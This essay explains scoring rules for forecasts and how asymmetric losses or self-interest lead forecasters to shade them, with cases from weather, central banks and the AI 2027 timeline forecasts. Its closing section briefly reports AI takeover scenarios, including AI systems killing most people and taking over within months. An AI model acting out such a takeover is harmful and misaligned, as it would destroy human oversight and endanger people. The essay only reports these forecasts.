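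Large forecasting competitions already work this way. In the M5 Uncertainty Competition, almost 900 teams forecast retail sales by giving nine quantiles for each quantity, and the organisers scored them with a version of pinball loss. Nine quantiles describe most of a distribution, so a reader can find a figure close to the one she needs, whatever her error ratio. The method fails if someone later reports the 10% quantile as "experts expect the machine in 3.3 years".

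### Weighting the decisions that matter

The bank can also ask for a probability and still give more weight to the errors that would hurt it. Suppose many banks follow the cost-loss rule, each replacing its encryption if Ruth's stated probability is above its own ratio c. If money is measured in units of the loss that protection would prevent, a false alarm wastes c, and a miss leaves a bank 1 − c worse off than if it had replaced its encryption.

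If p is the true probability, the average loss from a wrong decision is c(1 − p) for a bank that protects itself and (1 − c)p for one that doesn't. When Ruth states her belief, every bank does what is best given that belief. If she overstates it, nobody gains, and the banks with ratios between her belief and her statement spend money they should have saved.

If the forecaster is fined the total of all the banks' losses from wrong decisions, honesty minimises her expected fine because it minimises each bank's expected loss. This holds however many banks there are at each ratio. If the ratios are spread evenly from zero to one, the fine is exactly half the Brier score. The Brier score therefore gives every threshold equal weight, which suits a sponsor who doesn't know who will use the forecast.

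A bank that knows its threshold is 10% might count thresholds between 5% and 15% ten times as heavily as the rest. If a forecaster believes the probability is 10%, reporting 15% then raises her expected penalty by 0.025 instead of 0.0025, and reporting 10% still gives the lowest expected penalty. The rule still reflects the bank's nine-to-one costs, because at a threshold of 10% the penalty is 0.9 for a miss and 0.1 for a false alarm. Those costs affect how much precision matters to the bank at each probability, but Ruth can't lower her expected fine by exaggerating.

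The continuous ranked probability score evaluates a forecaster's whole distribution of dates by taking the Brier score for "the machine has arrived by this deadline" and adding it up over all possible deadlines. Buchweitz and colleagues note that this score stays proper if a sponsor weights some deadlines more heavily, but that simple weighting makes the logarithmic score improper.

Such weights can also have the opposite effect from the one intended. Suppose a sponsor who fears late forecasts gives early deadlines more weight, weighting each by one divided by the number of years away, and the machine arrives in year 8. A forecaster who was certain of year 6 is wrong about every deadline between years 6 and 8 and scores 0.29, where lower is better. A forecaster who was certain of year 10 is wrong about the deadlines between years 8 and 10, which have less weight, and scores 0.22. The sponsor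 has therefore penalised the forecast that was two years early more heavily than the one that was two years late. Neither forecaster could have improved her expected score by shading her forecast, but the weights still affect which of two mistaken forecasters gets the better score.

### Honest forecasters who are wrong

A scoring rule's propriety guarantees only that the correct distribution has the best expected score. It doesn't determine how two incorrect distributions compare, and most real forecasts are incorrect to some degree.

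Buchweitz and colleagues worked out which errors several proper scores penalise more. Suppose two forecasters both centre a normal distribution correctly, but one is vague and doubles the true standard deviation, while the other is overconfident and halves it. Under the logarithmic score, the average extra penalty is 0.32 for the vague forecaster and 0.81 for the overconfident one. The extension of the Brier score to continuous quantities also favours the vague forecaster. The continuous ranked probability score favours the overconfident forecaster, whose extra penalty is half the vague one's.

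They found the same pattern in real forecasts when they ranked ten leading forecasters of American Covid-19 deaths under both scores. The four with the widest distributions placed two positions higher on average under the logarithmic score than under the continuous ranked probability score, while the four with the narrowest placed 1.75 positions higher under the latter. An organiser who picks a score without considering this may unknowingly favour bold or cautious forecasters.

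Most of these scores penalise a distribution that is too early as much as one that is too late by the same amount. The exception is the logarithmic score when the distribution is lopsided, as Ruth's is. Shifting Ruth's distribution two years later would leave no probability on arrival in the first two years. Ruth puts that probability at about 2%, so by her beliefs the shifted forecast has an infinite expected penalty. Shifting her distribution two years earlier gives only a finite expected penalty. In the Covid-19 data, where forecasts usually had a long upper tail, forecasts that were too low likewise got better logarithmic scores than ones that were too high by the same amount.

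Buchweitz and colleagues argue that even an honest forecaster can have a reason to shade her forecast. If she knows exactly how variable a quantity has been but suspects that it may become more or less variable, she can improve her expected score by stating a different spread from the historical one. For a waiting time that follows an exponential distribution, she should state a wider spread under the continuous ranked probability and logarithmic scores, and a narrower one under the quadratic score.

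A forecaster who suspects a change doesn't fully believe the historical distribution. Her belief is an average over the futures she thinks possible, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is, and she still gets the best expected result under a proper score by reporting that average. She runs into difficulty when she has to choose from a set of distributions that excludes her belief, or when she hasn't worked out how likely each future is. Both problems are common among people who publish the output of a statistical model, and an analyst who widens her model's range for either reason isn't engaging in advocacy.

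### "The right mistake"

Forecasters who haven't agreed to any scoring formula can still claim afterwards that one kind of error was worth making. The psychologist Philip Tetlock often heard this claim. His *Expert Political Judgment* (2006) reports on roughly twenty years of forecasts by political and economic experts. He divides them into "foxes", who draw on many small ideas, and "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything. The foxes were more accurate. On a typical question, an expert spread ten points across three possible outcomes, such as a government losing strength, keeping its position or gaining strength at the next election (Collins, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*).

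When the experts' forecasts failed, they offered various excuses. One, quoted in the Long Now Foundation's (2007) write-up of a talk by Tetlock, was "It was the right mistake to make under the circumstances". An expert who overstated the chance of a war might say that a needless alarm was better than a surprise. This defence appeals to asymmetric loss, and in principle it could be a good one. If hedgehogs had been shading their probabilities to guard against the worse error, an ordinary accuracy score would make them look less knowledgeable than they were.

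Tetlock therefore tried adjusting the scores to help the hedgehogs, but Collins reports that all his attempts failed to close the gap. LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review, also titled *Expert Political Judgment*, gives more detail. Extreme optimists overestimated the chance of change for the better, extreme pessimists overestimated the chance of change for the worse, and both groups lowered the hedgehogs' average. No reasonable correction removed the hedgehogs' deficit. Tetlock also tried giving partial credit for near misses, which helped the hedgehogs more because they had more misses, but only implausibly large credits made them equal to the foxes.

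Adjustments that simply reduce the penalty for the error an expert minds less are improper, for the same reason that the bank's ninefold fine is. If Tetlock had announced them in advance, the experts would have had a reason to exaggerate. Applying them afterwards couldn't change the answers the experts had already given, but it could change which experts scored better.

Suppose two experts both believe the chance of war is 10%. One reports 10%, and the other reports 50% because she thinks a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. Their expected Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.25, and lower is better, so the honest expert scores much better. If the scorer multiplies the penalty by nine when war breaks out, the expected scores become 0.74 and 0.45, and the expert who exaggerated scores better.

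An improper adjustment of this kind therefore favors anyone who claims to have made "the right mistake", whether they shaded their forecast deliberately or overestimated the danger by accident and thought of the excuse later. If hedgehogs had known as much as foxes and had only shaded their forecasts because some errors are worse than others, a suitable adjustment should have brought them level with foxes or put them ahead. They stayed behind, which is good evidence that their values didn't account for the whole gap. Some individual hedgehogs may still have been shading, because a group average can hide a few careful people among many careless ones.

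Some hedgehogs offered a different defence: they had been trying to influence events or win over reporters, not aiming for accuracy. LeCompte reports that this motive seemed unrelated to experts' accuracy or to whether they were hedgehogs or foxes. That counts against blaming hedgehogs' errors on advocacy, at least in this study. But Tetlock had promised his experts anonymity, so exaggerating would have brought them no publicity, and they may well have exaggerated more on television.

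### When the forecaster cares about the decision

The proof that the Brier score is proper assumes that the forecaster cares only about her score. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, asks what happens when she also cares what people do with her forecast. In his example, a mayor planning an outdoor ceremony asks the local weather forecaster for the chance of rain. If the stated chance is high enough, the mayor will rent a banquet hall. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may get a small kickback.

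Suppose the mayor rents the hall if the forecaster reports at least a 30% chance of rain, and the kickback is $500. The mayor pays her $10,000 minus $10,000 times her Brier score. She believes the chance of rain is 20%.

| What she says | Expected fee | Kickback | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $8,400 | $0 | $8,400 |
| 30% | $8,300 | $500 | $8,800 |

Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 20% chance of happening and loses $10,000 for each point of her Brier score. Reporting 30% instead raises her expected score by (0.3 − 0.2)², or 0.01, which costs her $100. If she expects to gain more than $100 by influencing the decision, she does better by lying. The logarithmic score has the same problem, since the same misstatement raises it by only about 0.026 in expectation.

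These scores work because the expected score is lowest at the honest report, but the curve is flat at that minimum, so small departures raise the expected score by almost nothing. If the mayor multiplied all the payments by more than five, the expected loss from saying 30% would exceed the $500 kickback. But if the forecaster believed 29%, saying 30% would raise her expected score by only 0.0001, and the mayor would have to put more than $5 million at stake to outweigh the same kickback. The mayor could also keep the threshold secret. Boutilier shows that this weakens the temptation to exaggerate but doesn't remove it, because a forecaster who can guess the threshold fairly well can still gain by exaggerating.

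Boutilier's solution is for the mayor to subtract the forecaster's private benefit from her fee. The mayor announces the same proper score as before, but says she will deduct $500 if she rents the hall. The deduction cancels the kickback, so the forecaster's expected total is just the proper score: $8,400 if she says 20% and $8,300 if she says 30%. Boutilier calls such payments compensation rules. He proves that a rule makes honesty optimal exactly when it consists of a proper score minus the forecaster's benefit from the decision her report leads to. The mayor doesn't have to reveal her threshold in advance, as long as she keeps her promise to deduct the right amount for whatever she decides.

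Boutilier also describes a rule that compensates the expert for what she gives up. The mayor pays the forecaster $500 if the ceremony stays in the park and nothing if it moves to the hall. The forecaster ends up with $500 either way, so she has no reason to lie, tell the truth, or even check the weather. Boutilier therefore prefers rules that add a strictly proper score.

All these rules require the mayor to know the size of the kickback. If the mayor thinks it is $400 when it is $500, the forecaster still gains $100 from getting the hall rented, and will shade her forecast whenever her true belief is less than ten percentage points below the threshold. Boutilier proves that the forecaster's gain from misreporting is at most a small multiple of the mayor's uncertainty about the forecaster's interests. The harm to the mayor is also limited, because the forecaster shades only when her belief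 is close to the threshold, where the mayor is nearly indifferent between the park and the hall. A sponsor who roughly knows the forecaster's interests can therefore still get a useful forecast.

An expert can also refuse to take part if she expects the mayor to choose the hall without her advice. To be sure she takes part, the mayor has to guarantee her at least as much as she would get from her favourite decision. Boutilier concludes that decision makers should look for experts whose interests match their own, who have little at stake, or whom they can order to give a forecast.

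Technology forecasters who speak in public seldom fit any of these descriptions. A founder who needs investors to believe in an early date may have her whole company at stake. A campaigner who thinks a technology could kill many people may value a law against it more than any fee a sponsor could offer. A sponsor could not put an exact dollar figure on either interest and deduct it. There is also no single mayor, because investors, legislators and customers all act on the same published date, and none of them has a contract with the forecaster.

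### Forecasters whom nobody scores

Most of these forecasters never face a scoring rule. Cato Unbound's *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedeghogs* (2011) suggests that prominent academics would demand a high price to enter a public forecasting contest that recorded their accuracy, and that the patrons who fund their research show little interest in paying for such contests on the scale needed. Tetlock thought, in LeCompte's summary, that most people lack the means to check forecasts or don't think it worth the trouble. Instead they go by fame, institutional affiliation and the amount of detail in a scenario, which may be negatively related to accuracy. When nobody scores the forecasts, a forecaster competing for attention may gain more from predicting a striking date than she loses by being inaccurate.

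A shaded forecast is hard to detect from a few outcomes. Suppose Ruth believes 25% and says 50%. Her Brier score will be 0.25 whatever happens. An honest forecast would score 0.06 if the machine did not arrive and 0.56 if it did, so shading has a one-in-four chance of giving her the better score. To make the average difference twice its standard error, a scorer would need about 48 independent questions of the same kind, each with a stated probability and a deadline that has passed. Weather forecasters answer that many in a couple of months, but a technology forecaster may never do so.

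## What long runs of forecasts reveal about forecasters' motives

Ines, an invented technology columnist, tells her readers when new products will reach the shops. Of the 20 products whose dates have passed, five were on sale by the date she gave. She publishes no probabilities and has never said which kind of error she minds more, but a reader can estimate her error ratio from this record.

With straight-line costs, her best date is the quantile set by her error ratio. A calibrated forecaster who always states her 25% quantile will see a quarter of the events happen by the stated date. To work backwards, the reader finds the share of outcomes that fell below the forecast, s, and calculates

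error ratio = (1 − s)/s.

For Ines, s is 5/20, so the ratio is 3, the same as Omar's. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann developed this idea into a general method in *Estimating Loss Function Parameters* (2002). The method needs only the forecasts, the outcomes and some facts the forecaster could have known, so the reader doesn't have to know how she made her forecasts. They published it in *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss* (Elliott, Timmermann and Komunjer, 2005).

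### How much 20 forecasts can show

The standard error of Ines's share is √(0.25 × 0.75/20), or about 0.10. An exact 95% confidence interval runs from 9% to 49%, which corresponds to error ratios from 10.5 down to 1.04. Someone who always stated her median would have five or fewer products arrive in time about 2% of the time. The record is therefore fairly good evidence that Ines leans early, but little evidence of how far. A reader would need about 108 forecasts to separate a ratio of 3 from a ratio of 2 by two standard errors.

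These figures hold only if the outcomes are independent. If a single chip shortage delayed eight of the products, Ines's 20 forecasts provide much less evidence than 20 independent ones would.

The reader also has to count every forecast whose date has passed, including those for products that never appeared. Suppose six of the 15 products that missed Ines's dates still don't exist. Someone who checks only the products that exist will find that five of 14 arrived in time, and will put her ratio at 1.8. Adding products that have already arrived but whose forecast dates are still in the future causes a similar error, because the dates forecast for them can only have been too late.

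The answer also depends on how the loss grows with the error. If it grows with the square of the error, s becomes the share of the total error, in years, from forecasts that were too late. Suppose Ines's five late forecasts were each wrong by three years and the other fifteen by one year. Each group's errors add up to 15 years, so s is one half and her forecasts no longer imply any asymmetry. A sincere forecaster can seem to have an asymmetric loss for a similar reason. If Omar always stated his mean, events would arrive before his date 66% of the time, and a reader who assumed that loss was proportional to the error would conclude that he thought being too early was nearly twice as bad as being too late.

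Elliott and colleagues' method includes a check on whether any single ratio fits the record. If Ines uses her information well, s should be about the same whatever she knew when she wrote. Suppose the makers of eight products had already shown a prototype, and four of those eight products arrived by her date, compared with one of the other twelve. The shares, 50% and 8%, suggest she gave too little weight to prototypes. But even if prototypes made no difference, at least four of the five arrivals would be among those eight products about 6% of the time by chance. With so few forecasts, the check will often fail to detect bad forecasting.

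### Budget deficits

Elliott and colleagues applied the method to forecasts of government budget deficits in the G7 countries by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the OECD, a research and policy organisation of mostly rich countries. The IMF series ran from 1976 to 1995, with 20 forecasts per country. For Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States, the deficit was smaller than the IMF's current-year forecast in 15 or 17 of the 20 years. If the harm from an error is assumed to grow in proportion to its size, the IMF was forecasting as if understating a deficit were between three and six times as bad as overstating it by the same amount.

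When Elliott and colleagues assumed equal losses from overprediction and underprediction, they rejected rational forecasting in 36 of their tests at the 5% level. When they let the losses differ, they rejected it in seven. Some of that drop is automatic, because the simplest version of the test uses its only piece of information to estimate the ratio of the two losses, which leaves nothing to test. They also warn that the samples are small. An earlier analysis of the same data, by Michael Artis and Massimiliano Marcellino, had found inefficient IMF forecasts for five countries even after allowing for asymmetry. Elliott and colleagues attribute the disagreement to standard errors that ignored the uncertainty in the estimated ratio.

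The IMF might have overstated deficits because it wanted governments to spend less, because it found a surprise deficit more embarrassing than a surprise surplus, or because its models underestimated tax revenue. The counts are consistent with all three explanations. They are less consistent with a single institution-wide policy, because Canada's deficits were usually larger than forecast and France's errors were evenly split between overestimates and underestimates.

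### Inflation forecasts inside the Federal Reserve

Staff at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, forecast inflation before each meeting where policymakers set interest rates. The bank releases these forecasts only after five years, so a wish for publicity is unlikely to explain any bias in them.

The economists Christina and David Romer had found the Federal Reserve staff's inflation forecasts unbiased up to 1991. Capistrán Carmona (2005), in *Bias in Federal Reserve Inflation Forecasts*, showed that two opposite biases had cancelled out. Before Paul Volcker became chairman in August 1979, the staff usually forecast too little inflation. Afterwards they tended to forecast about half a percentage point too much. The published version, Capistrán (2008), describes the same reversal in forecasts from late 1968 to mid-1998.

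Capistrán assumed that loss grows with the square of the forecast error and estimated what ratio of losses from underprediction and overprediction would make these biases rational. Using 76 quarters of data from after Volcker's appointment, he estimated that the loss from underpredicting inflation was four times the loss from overpredicting it by the same amount, with a range of 2.3 to 9 at two standard errors either way. For the earlier period, he estimated that the loss from underprediction was only a third as large as the loss from overprediction, but he had just 41 observations and warns that so small a sample is likely to distort the estimate badly.

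He argues that a central bank sets interest rates so that its inflation forecast equals its target. If it thinks overshooting the target is worse than undershooting, it sets rates a little higher and expects inflation slightly below the target. The forecast still equals the target, so it includes a safety margin above the inflation the bank expects. On this account, a researcher has to remove that margin to find what the bank expected.

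The timing supports Capistrán, since Volcker and his successor Alan Greenspan had a reputation for disliking inflation more than earlier chairmen did. But inflation also rose through much of the 1970s and fell after the early 1980s, so forecasters who were slow to learn would have made errors in the same directions. Capistrán replies that slow learning does not easily explain why the bias lasted so long or why it changed sign. The change of sign seems a weak objection, because inflation also changed direction. The duration is a better objection, because nearly twenty years is a long time to repeat the same mistake.

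If the bias is a safety margin, it should also widen when inflation is harder to predict. Capistrán found that the staff's errors after 1979 were related to how much private forecasters disagreed, which he used as a rough measure of uncertainty. But his regression had no constant term, so even a fixed bias of half a point would have produced a relation. He also excluded current-quarter forecasts from his main estimate because they implied a different ratio from the rest. That difference fits poorly with the idea that the ratio reflects a stable preference about inflation.

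### Company earnings

Financial analysts forecast the earnings of thousands of companies, and researchers have often found the forecasts too high on average. Analysts may be motivated to stay on good terms with the managers who give them information. But earnings are lopsided, because a company that usually makes a steady profit occasionally reports a huge loss.

Suppose a company earns $2 a share in four years out of five and loses $1 a share in the fifth. Its median earnings are $2 a share and its mean is $1.40. An analyst who forecasts $2 every year will be exactly right 80% of the time, but her forecasts will be 60 cents too high on average. In 2003 the accounting researchers Zhaoyang Gu and Joanna Wu argued that this kind of skewness accounts for a substantial part of analysts' apparent optimism.

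Analysts have often started the year with earnings forecasts that were too high, then cut them before the announcement to a level the company could beat. A fixed asymmetric loss function can't easily account for a bias that changes direction. Scott Richardson, Siew Hong Teoh and Peter Wysocki reported in 2004 that this pattern was strongest where the company or its managers sold shares after the announcement, when a pleasant surprise would be most useful to them. This is better evidence of a motive than the average error, because it links the size of the bias to what somebody stood to gain.

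### A 20% chance of rain

Weather forecasters leave much longer records than economists. People have long suspected commercial forecasters of a "wet bias", overstating the chance of rain because viewers mind unexpected rain more than carrying an umbrella they don't need.

Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, checked 169,163 forecasts for 42 American locations between November 2004 and January 2006. The Weather Channel's same-day forecasts gave an average 23.2% chance of rain, and rain fell 18.0% of the time. When the channel forecast a 20% chance, it rained only 5.5% of the time. With 4,930 such forecasts, the standard error of that figure is about 0.3 percentage points, so chance can't explain the gap.

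The Weather Channel's forecasts don't fit a simple model in which the gap comes from a heavier penalty for misses, although they might fit some other loss function. If the channel were acting as Ruth should under that penalty, its stated odds would be its believed odds times a fixed number. A stated 20% is odds of one to four, and rain on 5.5% of days is odds of about one to 17, so the number would be about 4.3. A stated 40% should then mean rain 13% of the time, but Bickel and Kim found that same-day forecasts from 40% to 90% were well calibrated.

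Bickel and Kim suggest that the channel's meteorologists could have raised the low probabilities without meaning to. The meteorologists changed a verbal forecast, such as "partly cloudy", rather than the probabilities themselves, and a program then adjusted the probabilities as little as needed to match the new words. The program counted anything up to 29% as dry, and seems to have treated all dry probabilities as nearly equivalent.

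The forecasts for eight days ahead support the same conclusion. People rarely adjusted them, yet their average bias was also 5.2 points. The computer gave a 60% chance of rain in about a quarter of them and almost never gave 50%. Forecasting the long-run frequency of rain every day would have been more accurate.

In *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011) compared The Weather Channel's forecasts with those of another company, CustomWeather, and the government's National Weather Service, using almost 13 million forecasts for 734 weather stations from November 2008 to October 2010. The table gives the average stated chance of rain minus the share of periods when it rained, in percentage points.

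| Forecaster | Next day, October–March | Next day, April–September | Three days ahead, October–March | Three days ahead, April–September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Weather Service | −1.7 | −3.0 | −5.0 | −6.0 |
| The Weather Channel | +3.2 | +0.6 | −2.0 | −2.6 |
| CustomWeather | −3.0 | −6.4 | −0.8 | −1.7 |

Only The Weather Channel's next-day forecasts overstated the chance of precipitation on average. If commercial pressure produced this wet bias, CustomWeather should have had one too, unless its business customers minded unexpected rain less than television viewers did. The government's forecasts understated the chance of precipitation, partly because its website left out probabilities of 0% and usually 10%, and Bickel and colleagues counted every blank as zero, as they thought most users would.

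### Asking the same person twice

It is hard to tell from forecasts and outcomes alone whether a forecaster shaded her forecast or believed something false. The Survey of Professional Forecasters avoids this problem by asking each forecaster for both point forecasts and probabilities. A mistaken view of the economy should affect both, so a disagreement between them reveals something about how she turns her beliefs into a stated forecast, even before the outcome is known.

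Suppose an economist gives a 45% chance to growth below 2%, a 30% chance to growth between 2% and 3%, and a 25% chance to anything higher. If her point forecast is 3.4%, she thinks there is at least a 75% chance that growth will be lower. Assuming the harm from an error grows in proportion to its size, 3.4% is her best forecast only if she considers understating growth at least three times as bad as overstating it by the same amount. Her single form therefore sets a lower limit of 3 on her ratio, while Ines's 20 columns couldn't rule out a ratio barely above 1.

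Engelberg and colleagues studied survey responses from 1992 to 2004. A minority of forecasters gave point forecasts that were more favourable than their own probabilities implied, and they tended to do so again in later surveys, so the gaps weren't just random errors in filling in the form.

Either a fixed habit or a stable asymmetric loss would explain this persistence. But "favourable" means high growth and low inflation, so the loss explanation requires that these economists minded understating growth more than overstating it, and the reverse for inflation. Capistrán's estimate for the Federal Reserve after 1979 has the opposite asymmetry for inflation. The survey doesn't attach names to individual answers, so favourable figures wouldn't win an economist much attention, though she may be repeating a forecast that her employer publishes elsewhere. She may also have updated her point forecast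 after good news and left last quarter's probabilities unchanged.

Engelberg and colleagues concluded that surveys should ask for probabilities instead of point forecasts. That is sensible for anyone who wants to know what economists believe, but it would remove the best evidence of shading, which is a mismatch between a forecaster's point forecast and her probabilities. Even when a survey collects both, readers can't detect shading this way if she has shaded her probabilities to match her point forecast.

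### Standing out and fitting in

Some forecasters care more about beating their rivals than about the direction of their errors. Suppose ten forecasters share all of Ruth's beliefs, and a newspaper will profile whoever comes closest to the true arrival date of the code-breaking computer. If they all say eight years, each has a one-in-ten chance of the profile. If one of them says 7.9 years instead, she wins whenever the machine arrives within 7.95 years, which is almost half the time. The change nearly quintuples her chance of winning and makes her forecast hardly any less accurate.

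The others can do the same, so the forecasts spread out. If 40% of the forecasters choose dates in a range that has only 25% of the probability, some of them would do better by choosing dates outside it. With many contestants, the spreading stops roughly when each range's share of the forecasts matches its probability. Out of 100 forecasters who each have a median estimate of eight years, about 25 would then forecast less than five years, and ten would forecast almost 20 years or more.

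In 1999, David Laster, Paul Bennett and In Sun Geoum published a model in which employers pay forecasters both for accuracy and for the publicity they bring by being right. In the model, the forecasters who gain most from publicity stray furthest from the consensus. In two decades of American growth forecasts, forecasters' distance from the consensus varied by their employers' industry as Laster, Bennett and Geoum expected.

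The spread of opinions alone doesn't reveal a contest, because asymmetric loss can also make forecasters disagree. Timmermann and Capistrán (2006) use it to explain disagreement among inflation forecasters in *Disagreement and Biases in Inflation Expectations*. Suppose two forecasters agree on a normal distribution for next year's inflation, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. One thinks a forecast that is too low is three times as bad as one that is too high, and the other thinks the reverse. If loss is proportional to the size of the error, their forecasts should differ by 1.35 points, and if the standard deviation doubles, so does the difference. A forecaster in a contest tries to make a forecast that few others have made, so she may be above the consensus one year and below it the next, while one who always weighs the two kinds of error in the same ratio should usually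 stay on the same side.

A concern for reputation can have the opposite effect from a contest, pulling forecasts toward the consensus. Suppose the consensus is that the machine will arrive in eight years, but Ruth has new evidence that, taken alone, points to four. She trusts the two equally, so she believes six. Her employers will later judge the quality of her evidence by comparing it with the arrival date. If they take her forecasts as honest, they will infer from a forecast of six that her evidence pointed to four. But Ruth expects the machine in six years, so she would rather they thought her evidence had pointed to six. An honest forecaster with evidence pointing to six would have averaged it with the consensus and said seven, so Ruth says seven.

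Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen, who compared the two motives in a 2006 paper, also considered what happens when the employers expect this. Ruth can then no longer gain by moving towards the consensus. But she still can't convey her evidence exactly, because her employers know that she would misstate it if they believed her. In the paper's model, the resulting forecasts are vague but not biased in either direction.

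A long record of forecasts makes it possible to test for both motives. Across many cases like Ruth's, the outcomes would average six years. If she says six, they should fall about equally on either side of her forecast. If she says five to stand out, they will fall more often on the side nearer the consensus. If she says seven to protect her reputation, they will fall more often on the side farther from it. The test must use the consensus Ruth could see when she made her forecast, and it works only if she is reporting something close to a median. It also can't distinguish a wish to stand out from overconfidence, because someone who trusts her own evidence too much will sincerely say five.

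### Why technology pundits are harder to judge

Ines's 20 dates don't reveal her motive either. She may fear being late, want exciting columns, or believe what manufacturers tell her. Each explanation fits the same record, in which five of the 20 products arrived by her date. Timmermann and colleagues' warning about tests of rationality applies to her as much as to any economist. A reader could learn more from the dates she gave privately to a shop that was deciding how much stock to order, or from whether her dates changed when she switched jobs.

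Most people who forecast technology in public haven't made even 20 comparable dated forecasts. Suppose a pundit has made five dated forecasts and none of the technologies arrived in time. An honest forecaster who always stated her median would have the same record one time in 32. The 95% confidence interval for the pundit's error ratio runs from 0.9 to infinity. If the five technologies were a fusion reactor, a flying car, a household robot, a code-breaking computer and a cancer vaccine, he probably didn't weigh errors the same way for all of them, so he may have no single ratio to estimate.

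Pooling forecasts from many pundits makes the sample larger, but opposite biases can cancel, as they did in the Federal Reserve's forecasts up to 1991. Suppose an auditor collects ten forecast dates from each of 100 calibrated pundits, half with an error ratio of 3 and half with 1/3. About half of the 1,000 events will arrive by the stated date, and the auditor may conclude that these pundits state their medians, though none of them does.

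## AI forecasts published as warnings

The scenario *AI 2027* was written partly to make people take the danger of AI seriously, and the year in its title was earlier than most of its authors expected. Readers also have the authors' median forecasts, the probabilities around them, and a dated list of the times they changed their minds.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI might go from clumsy assistants to systems much better than the best humans at every intellectual task by about the end of 2027. In the scenario, AI systems take over writing software early that year and then speed up the research that produces their successors. In one of the two endings, the AI systems kill almost everyone in 2030.

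AI 2027's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher who founded the AI Futures Project to write the scenario. His coauthors were the forecaster Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more engaging. In the foreword, they say that the scenario is not a recommendation and that their "goal is predictive accuracy."

### Medians that moved both ways

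The group forecasts several milestones. An Automated Coder is an AI so capable that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A company with a Superhuman AI Researcher would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The group defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

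| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Year in the title | 2027 | 2027 |
| April 2025 | AGI, median | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | AGI, median | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder, median | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | AGI, median | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder, median | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
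| August 2026 | Automated Coder, median | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher, median | 2027 | 2027 |

The first AGI medians come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the coding medians for April 2026. It also gives a shift of about a year and a half in the AGI medians, which the table subtracts from the January dates. The other authors' medians at publication are less precise. Alexander wrote that his and the rest of the team's were later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s.

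Kokotajlo moved his AGI median later four times between February 2025 and January 2026. Someone who only wanted to publish early dates would have had little reason to announce those changes. In April 2025, two versions of the model from Lifland's group gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, a milestone slightly more demanding than the Automated Coder. He gave a later date, 2030, because he thought the model might be flawed or incomplete.

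Factors unrelated to evidence or advocacy also influenced Lifland's dates. In 2021 his AGI median was 2060, and he assumed that people worried about AI were biased towards short timelines. He brought the median forward to 2035 in mid-2024, partly, he thinks, because he had been spending time around people who expected AGI sooner. A whole community's dates can drift in this way without anyone deliberately skewing a forecast.

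By August 2026 the group had three methods of forecasting the Automated Coder, which separately extrapolated the length of coding tasks AI can complete, how much AI speeds up programmers, and AI companies' revenue. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) found the agreement between the three methods somewhat encouraging. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledged that they might unconsciously have picked values that confirmed their existing views.

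The newest revision, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), came out on 10 November 2026. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues took this to mean that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and put the chance of AGI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. So the best-known forecasters of early AGI had underestimated the pace of AI progress.

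In the same post, they called for an urgent pause or slowdown in frontier AI development. Others also paired forecasts with advice that month. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause until security and methods of controlling AI are much better.

Tadepalli (2026) disputes the November reasoning in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*. Tadepalli largely agreed with METR's findings at first but thinks people are changing their forecasts too quickly. METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research, while people who expect AGI much later usually argue that the difficult part comes afterwards, for instance because AI companies can't easily collect data about other kinds of work. Faster AI research doesn't settle that argument. Tadepalli objects to an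 inference, and the objection would apply just as well if the group had no interest in warning anybody.

Since August, the group's dates have also been conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. Before then the authors hadn't agreed on this condition, and some were already assuming it although their published notes implied otherwise. If governments heed the warning and stop AI development, the condition fails, and nobody can count the date as a false alarm. That is a sensible way to warn people about what will happen if they do nothing. The change also means that the August and November medians aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

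### How the delay grew in the newspapers

In January 2026 the Guardian ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". Kokotajlo had become less confident that AGI was close. His median forecast for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030, a shift of about two and a half years if "2028" means the middle of that year, as it does in the group's own records.

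Several newspapers overstated the change in Kokotajlo's forecast because they measured it from the wrong number. The 2027 in the title was his mode, the year he thought most likely, not his median. Measuring from the middle of 2027 to his new median gives a delay of three and a half years, a year more than the median had actually moved. Comparing modes would have given a delay of only one year, since his most likely year for AGI was 2028 when he updated his forecast in August.

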